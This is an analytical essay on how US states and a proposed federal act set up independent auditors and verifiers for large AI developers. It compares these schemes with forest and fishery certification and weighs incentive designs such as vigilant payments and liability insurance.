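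The act calls approved auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs), a term also used in the other proposals for government-approved private bodies that assess AI systems or developers. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It has no deadline for approving IVOs and no limit on how many it can approve. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

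No company has to hire an IVO under the framework, which the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes as voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, still objected that state approval could favour particular methods too early and create an expectation that companies need an IVO. The first concern is reasonable, since nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether an AI system is safe, but the act partly addresses it by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly.

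A companion law, AB 1405, covers a broader group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone must register with the same agency before selling or carrying out a covered AI audit. Registration is much weaker than accreditation. The auditor pays a fee and supplies information about its services and methods, which the state publishes with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but it does not have to inspect audits as ASI does in forestry.

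Under the independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job with the client in the area under audit. They must tell the client about any important gaps in their access to evidence. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars this only while the audit is under way, so an individual auditor could join the company soon after signing the report.

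The definition of an audit also changed. An earlier draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements in areas such as safety and reliability. Both enacted laws instead define a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This shifts the audits from results towards management systems, although an IVO must still have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems themselves.

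### Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors

Illinois took almost the opposite approach in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Each developer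 sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk.

The developer chooses and pays an auditor, which reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A developer with lenient thresholds could therefore receive a favourable report for following them, as it could under a management-system standard.

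No state body approves the auditors, but they must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies, which could make it hard to check a complicated claim later.

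The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit may expose weaknesses that regulators and claimants can use against them. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that a good audit may reassure customers and investors and reveal problems before they lead to a lawsuit. A good result gives the developer no legal protection under the audit provisions.

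A developer could hire a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit but is not required to. Few IVOs are likely to be available for the first round of audits, because Illinois audits begin on the same day California's criteria are due.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut offers companies a benefit for volunteering. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030. The legislature passed another bill the same month to replace that section with "substantially similar" provisions, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026).

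Each applicant names the risks it will check, such as personal injury or breaches of privacy. For each risk, it then proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. If the department approves the applicant, the two sign an agreement that sets the programme's scope and minimum auditing standards. The IVO must reassess a verified model after any material change, which could be a heavy burden if developers update their models as often as Ball observed.

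A verified company can use its status as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but only for a risk that the state approved the IVO to check. It cannot use verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

The department can remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This directly penalizes poor verification, but only after someone has been harmed.

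Fathom, which promoted the pilot, quoted Hadfield's description of it as a working version of independent verification in which "government sets the safety outcomes". The statute gives verifiers a larger role than this suggests, because they make the first proposal for what counts as acceptable risk when they apply for approval. The department could insist on strict targets before approving anyone, but if five IVOs propose different targets for the same risk and the department accepts them all, companies will be able to choose among standards as well as auditors.

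The table compares the four enacted laws.

| Law | Who approves verifiers | How many | Who picks and pays | Whose standard | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No limit | The company may hire and pay an IVO | Methods the IVO proposes, under the agency's criteria | A court can consider the audit as evidence |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors without endorsing them | No limit | The client | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Nothing specific |
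| Illinois | Nobody | No limit | The developer | State requirements and the developer's own framework | Compliance with the law |
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection | Five at most | The company volunteers; no rule on payment | Targets the IVO proposes and the state accepts | Evidence for some private lawsuits |

Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. By then the state should know whether companies take part, but it will probably be too early to tell whether verified models cause less harm. The evaluators must also recommend whether to recognise other states' independent verification organisations. Virginia may have some by then. Its legislature has ordered a study of how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

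### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory checks with approved verifiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which the House of Representatives sent to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the federal bill, a licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and a third-party auditor would certify that the company followed the framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Illinois requires only the audit. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit in Illinois and still fail the IVO's assessment under the federal bill.

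The Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria and intervene directly only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, adds that IVOs would have to be independent of the AI industry and assess each very large developer at least every six months. After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion. IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. This might encourage firms to enter the market, but it would also remove one penalty for careless work.

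Fathom praises the bill for holding every verifier to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, while letting them compete over methods. As written, this is more like auditors competing under FSC's standard than FSC competing with SFI. But "adequate" is open to wide interpretation, and if each verifier develops its own test of adequacy, developers may in practice face rival standards.

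### Who could compete for the work

California's SB 813 allows companies, non-profits and universities to become IVOs. Some specialist firms already sell AI audits. One of them, BABL AI, supported an early version of AB 1405 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A state register would help such a firm show clients that it operates legally, and requiring registration would keep out unregistered competitors.

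Accounting firms have an advantage in California. The state treats licensed accountants as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence and audit reports if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, rather than the AI agency, investigates complaints about them. Accountants know how to test internal controls, which is how the law defines a covered audit. They may know much less about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they could hire or contract people who do, as Illinois expressly allows.

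The Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI regulation, points to financial auditing as the model for AI safety verifiers. It argues that auditors protect their reputations because a single fraud can destroy them, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite having a valuable reputation to protect, so the example also shows that this incentive can fail.

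Product-testing and certification firms could also enter the market. Some of their work might build on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It is a system-based standard like ISO 14001, so a certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

The state laws allow for such certificates. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to list the standards they apply, including any from ISO or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under SB 813, the agency is to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The agency should also accept reports that companies obtained for similar purposes, if those reports meet its requirements. This would spare developers some duplicate audits and help firms that already certify management systems, whose methods are easier to reuse than new tests of dangerous capabilities.

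Non-profit evaluators such as METR specialise in testing those capabilities, but there may be too few of them to audit every large developer regularly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's earlier frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

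## Which lessons carry over to AI verifiers

Researchers were comparing AI certification with older schemes several years before any state passed a law on verifiers. Some of their expectations can be checked against the 2026 laws.

### What earlier comparisons expected

In 2022 Auld, Casovan and colleagues described three ways companies and campaigners use private rules to deal with governments. They can fend off regulation, push a government into adopting particular rules, or inspire it by showing what better rules could look like. These categories come from research on private governance in other fields, and Auld had earlier studied forest certification with Cashore. The timber industry used private rules to fend off regulation when it created SFI partly to improve the political climate for forestry.

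Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues explain in *Governing AI* (2022) that fending off the state lets companies keep their autonomy, while working with it can get them stable rules that also bind their competitors. Auld and colleagues thought that most private work on AI standards in 2022 took the second approach, engaging with the state to push for rules. They expected growing demands on companies, well-publicised failures, and rules tailored to particular industries or countries to disturb this pattern. Two of these researchers worked for the Responsible AI Institute, which cites its own certification programme as an example of this approach, so they had a stake in the subject.

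Fathom's campaign fits the second pathway well, since it turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Publicised failures may have helped too. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes California's governor referring to "recent incidents" when he signed the two bills. But the software industry resisted part of the same legislation. BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed standards commission and a requirement that the state write minimum and advanced safety standards. The first two pathways can therefore overlap, because an industry can help shape a law on verifiers and use the same talks to keep the state from setting standards.

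Benjamin Faveri's *Informing Emerging AI Certification Programs Through Three Case Studies* draws on environmental protection, food and banking. It argues that AI develops faster than legislatures can act, which leaves private certification as a possible answer. Three legislatures have since acted within five months, but their laws have gaps. Faveri lists three parts of a certification programme: a standard with a logo, accreditation bodies and accredited auditors. California will approve auditors but has set no common standard for them to apply, and Illinois requires audits without accrediting anyone.

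*Design-by-Analogy* (Faveri and Auld, 2024) reports that certification schemes usually enforce their rules by suspending certificates or revoking membership, often after repeated violations. A forest company that loses its certificate may lose customers, but an AI developer in California would lose less because the state does not require it to be certified.

Faveri and Auld suggest in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that policymakers could at least require an assessment without specifying what it must contain. This would get assessments started, but companies might choose ones that demand little. In forestry, most large companies in Canada's Maritime provinces chose a certificate with no rules about forest management.

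The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts in early 2023 on fields including sustainability, cybersecurity and aerospace. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, because it first needs standards and assessment methods. CDEI therefore doubted that voluntary certificates for AI were ready to establish trust. It suggested that compulsory rules might suit safety and voluntary certificates might suit matters such as fairness. Illinois has followed that suggestion by making safety audits compulsory, while California and Connecticut have made safety verification voluntary. All three states acted before there was an agreed way to test for the worst risks.

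### How far the comparison holds

Forest and fishery schemes get their authority from buyers, while an approved AI verifier gets part of its authority from the state. A state agency can therefore refuse to approve both a careless verifier and a careful one that applies a weak standard, which ASI cannot do in forestry.

The agency is also a single target for lobbying. Alaska's salmon processors won back Walmart after members of Congress took up their case, and an AI developer could seek similar help against a strict agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.

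AI verifiers have far fewer potential clients than forestry auditors. Gardner and Bonthuys (2025), in *The Scaling Series*, count 60,000 FSC chain-of-custody certificates in 2024, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A verifier with four AI clients could lose a quarter of its income by offending one of them, while an auditor with 500 forest clients can afford to lose one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

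Having so few developers makes supervision easier, because an agency could repeat some of their audits itself. But it rules out the kind of evidence that exposed lenient forest auditors. Isman had thousands of audits to compare. With only five developers, nobody could reliably estimate how strict a verifier is compared with others.

Certification has done best in sectors with large producers and large purchasers, according to the National Research Council's review. AI may partly fit this pattern, because developers sell much of their service to other businesses. A bank that buys an AI model can demand evidence much as Home Depot could from a sawmill. The bank has good reason to check whether the model makes costly mistakes in its own business, but much less reason to check whether it could help a stranger build a weapon, since most of that harm would fall on other people.

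Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2024), in *Green Gatekeepers*, explain why such buyers do little to discipline a certifier. People who rely on a false environmental certificate often lose nothing themselves, and the science may be too complex for them to investigate. They may also enjoy feeling that they have behaved well. The last reason hardly applies to a bank buying software, but the first two apply to catastrophic AI risk at least as strongly as to timber.

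Bad practice is also easier to hide in AI than in forestry. Campaigners can photograph a clearcut, and satellites can measure lost tree cover. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is public, but not one that a developer uses only internally, and they cannot see whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. Fisheries are a closer comparison, because auditors there rely on estimates of fish they cannot see. But public institutes produce many of those estimates, whereas most of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to its developer.

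An FSC certificate lasts five years, which would be far too long for an AI model. CDEI notes that constantly changing products are hard to certify, and that more detailed certificates generally have a shorter useful life. One approach it takes from cybersecurity is to assess a system as a whole rather than individual measurements. A verifier could similarly certify a developer's safety procedures instead of each model. That certificate would last longer, but developers with very different results could pass, as companies can under system-based forest standards.

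The speed of AI development also leaves less time for rival schemes to improve each other. SFI took about seven years to move from its first standard to a separate board, under steady pressure from campaigners. In the same amount of time, AI developers would release many generations of models.

### A weak verifier among five developers

Harm to forests mostly builds up gradually, so a scheme can correct its rules after seeing what went wrong. A single AI catastrophe could do irreversible damage, so the chance of even one failure matters.

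Suppose there are five developers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if it uses a strict verifier, 3 per cent with a weak verifier and 5 per cent with none. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where p₁ to p₅ are the five developers' individual risks.

| Developers with strict verifier | With weak verifier | With none | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
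|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 16.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 14.1% |

If all five developers start with the strict verifier and two move to the weak one, the risk rises from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent. If instead three of the five start with no verifier and then accept the weak one, the risk falls from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. Even if the other two then left the strict verifier for the weak one, the risk would be 14.1 per cent, still below the original 16.0.

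As with forest labels, the effect of a weak verifier depends on whom it attracts. When verification is voluntary, a weak verifier may attract developers that would otherwise go unverified, but when the law requires every developer to hire a verifier, it can only take clients from stricter ones. Keeping weak verifiers out is therefore more important when audits are compulsory. Illinois requires audits but does not require auditors to be approved.

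A strict forest scheme can also add to total protection by demanding more of its members, but good AI developers cannot make up for bad ones in this way. Even if the two strictly verified developers eliminated their own risk, the three without a verifier would still leave a 14.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all five stayed with the strict verifier, the chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent, so bringing everyone up to the best available standard might not be enough.

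### Who appoints and supervises verifiers

Under most current plans, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because it gives verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. Isman's finding that forest managers would pay extra for leniency supports this objection. California's ban on payment by result does not remove the problem, because a developer can still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again.

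An accreditation body that can expel lenient verifiers would reduce the problem, as ASI has in forestry. CDEI also recommends removing certifiers that perform badly, but warns that overly strict entry requirements could keep out new firms with better methods. In Isman's simulations, expulsion also drove some forests out of the scheme. With only a few AI verifiers, expelling one could also leave developers waiting for an assessment.

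Expulsion should work better where the law requires audits, because developers cannot drop out. No state has yet combined compulsory audits with approved auditors, though the federal FRONTIER Act would.

An agency also has to find out which verifiers are lenient, as ASI does through its inspections. The final text of California's SB 813, as published by GovBuddy, lists grounds for suspending a verifier, including conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, but does not require the agency to inspect a verifier's work.

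A more direct answer to the objection that developers pay their own verifiers is to have someone else choose the verifier, as Earthsight proposed for forests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. An auditor could then fail a developer without worrying that the developer wouldn't hire it again.

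Isman pointed out that forestry companies assigned a strict auditor can leave a voluntary scheme. The clearinghouse's fees would be opt-in, so it could have the same problem unless another law made the audits compulsory. Random assignment might also give a developer an auditor who knows little about the risks of its models. The clearinghouse could avoid that by choosing at random among auditors with the right expertise, if there are enough of them.

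### What outsiders can see and challenge

Isman could compare FSC's auditors because their reports are public, unlike PEFC's audit results. Such secrecy is common among environmental certifiers. Enriques and colleagues collected data on 456 of them in 25 industries and found that many did not even disclose the standards they followed.

Publishing an AI audit that describes a weakness in detail could help an attacker, but most of what outsiders need to judge a verifier is less sensitive. A verifier could publish its standard, the time it spent, the access it had, the number of serious faults it found, and how many of them the developer corrected. CDEI observes that transparency does not have to mean publishing everything. Readers would still need to treat the number of faults with care, since a strict verifier may find more faults in a safer company than a lenient verifier finds in a less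 safe one.

Illinois goes some way towards this by requiring developers to publish a redacted audit report. California's approved verifiers must report each year on their methods and any changes to their governance or funding, but they do not have to disclose what their assessments found. If they redact the annual report, they must explain why and keep the missing information for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it later.

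Outsiders who see a mistake also need a way to challenge it. MSC's objection procedure rarely stopped a certificate, and its adjudicators could not decide for themselves whether a fishery was sustainable. An objection procedure for AI verifiers could let a panel of experts reconsider the safety judgement.

Developers might reasonably object that rivals would use the procedure to delay their products, just as tuna industry groups opposed a competing fishery's certificate. A short deadline and a requirement to present evidence of a safety problem would limit this. Outsiders might have trouble getting that evidence, so some of it may have to come from the verifiers' own staff. According to CalMatters, California's AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from retaliating against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing.

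### Who decides what is safe enough

FSC's voting chambers keep companies from writing the rules alone. The working groups that will advise California's agency lack this safeguard because the act gives safety experts and company engineers no votes or fixed shares of the seats. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Voting chambers would give affected groups some power to prevent this.

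But chambers can be slow, which is why MSC chose a board instead. This is a serious fault in a field where the tests change every few months. The chambers could leave the choice of tests to verifiers and vote only on how much risk is acceptable, which should change less often. Hadfield and Clark would have elected governments set the acceptable level of risk, and governments have a better claim to represent the public than any set of chambers. Chambers therefore make more sense where a government has declined to set that level, as in Connecticut, where verifiers propose it themselves.

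Another way to stop verifiers from competing on weak standards is to judge them all against a common benchmark, as Britain did with timber schemes and GSSI does with seafood. Connecticut could set one target for each risk and require every verifier to meet it. This would prevent developers from choosing the verifier with the easiest target, but it would also remove the reward for exceeding the state's target, as Britain's timber policy did.

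A compulsory minimum combined with a higher grade that customers or courts could reward would partly solve this. The earlier version of SB 813 had similar minimum and advanced safety standards, which the August amendments removed.

A common benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If every AI verifier used the same narrow test, they would all miss the same dangers. A benchmark that sets the acceptable level of risk and lets verifiers choose their own tests would reduce this problem, but it would make their results harder to compare.

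### Paying verifiers for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) modelled a regulatory market that rewards verifiers for each fault they find, and concluded that this incentive would fail.

In the model, a verifier first chooses between thorough and lax checks. Thorough checks catch 60 per cent of unsafe developers and cost the verifier 1 unit, while lax checks cost nothing and catch none. Developers can see how thorough the verifier is before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Many learn to do so only when the verifier is thorough.

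Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe developer. A thorough verifier deters developers from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested, while a lax verifier loses nothing. Verifiers therefore stop investing, and developers become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every verifier 1.2 and taking the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. They call this a vigilant incentive. The table shows what a verifier earns when developers behave safely only under thorough checks.

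| Government payment | Thorough verifier | Lax verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe developers | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn for missing them | 0.2 | 0 |

With the second kind of payment, thorough checks pay better as long as the government offers more than the 1 unit they cost. In the simulations, this led many, but not all, verifiers to become thorough. A government regulator equally able to detect unsafe behaviour reduced risk further, but it also slowed developers when society would have preferred them to take the risk.

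The model assigns developers to verifiers, so it leaves out the main problem in forestry. If developers could choose their verifiers and paid lax ones an extra 0.5, a lax verifier would earn 0.5 and a thorough one only 0.2. The government would then have to pay more than 1.5 to make thoroughness worthwhile. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that developers would probably pay more for favourable treatment, but add that some might value a prestigious verifier.

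A vigilant incentive also works only if the government can discover what a verifier missed. Connecticut's rule for removing verifiers relies on harm to reveal their mistakes, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The government could instead repeat a sample of assessments, as ASI does in forestry, or secretly give verifiers a model with a known fault. Either method would require the government to employ experts, whose scarcity is one reason for using private verifiers, but far fewer than if it assessed every model itself.

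### Insurance instead of hired verifiers

AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to be strict. Forestry and fisheries offer no real precedent for this, since nobody has to insure the public against harm from a badly managed forest.

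Trout (2024) describes a compulsory programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would reflect risk, and Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This fee would discourage very large runs, but on its own it would not reward a developer for making a run of a given size safer.

An insurer can offer that reward only if it knows which developers are safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers currently cannot see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. An article from LawAI, whose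 author works for an AI insurer, raises the possibility that insurers will mainly use legal manoeuvres to shield customers from liability.

CSIS focuses mostly on the many businesses that use AI. An insurer could inspect a handful of developers much more closely, and could refuse to cover any that denied it access. It might hire the same specialist firms that would otherwise work for the developers, but those firms would then answer to a client that loses money if they miss something. Rare catastrophes would still be hard to price, and an insurer could collect premiums for years before finding out that it had charged too little. The largest catastrophes could cost more than any insurer could pay.

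The developers could instead insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that shared liability would give them a reason to monitor one another, and notes that many large American law firms run mutual insurers even though they compete for clients. In the example with two strictly verified developers and three unverified ones, suppose each paid a fifth of the cost of any catastrophe. A strictly verified developer would expect to pay 3.4 per cent of the cost of one catastrophe each year, compared with 1 per cent if it paid only for its own failures, so it would have good reason to press the other three to improve.

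But equal shares would cut an unverified developer's expected cost from 5 to 3.4 per cent, which would weaken its reason to be careful. The mutual insurer would have to charge riskier members more, and it would still need verifiers to identify them.
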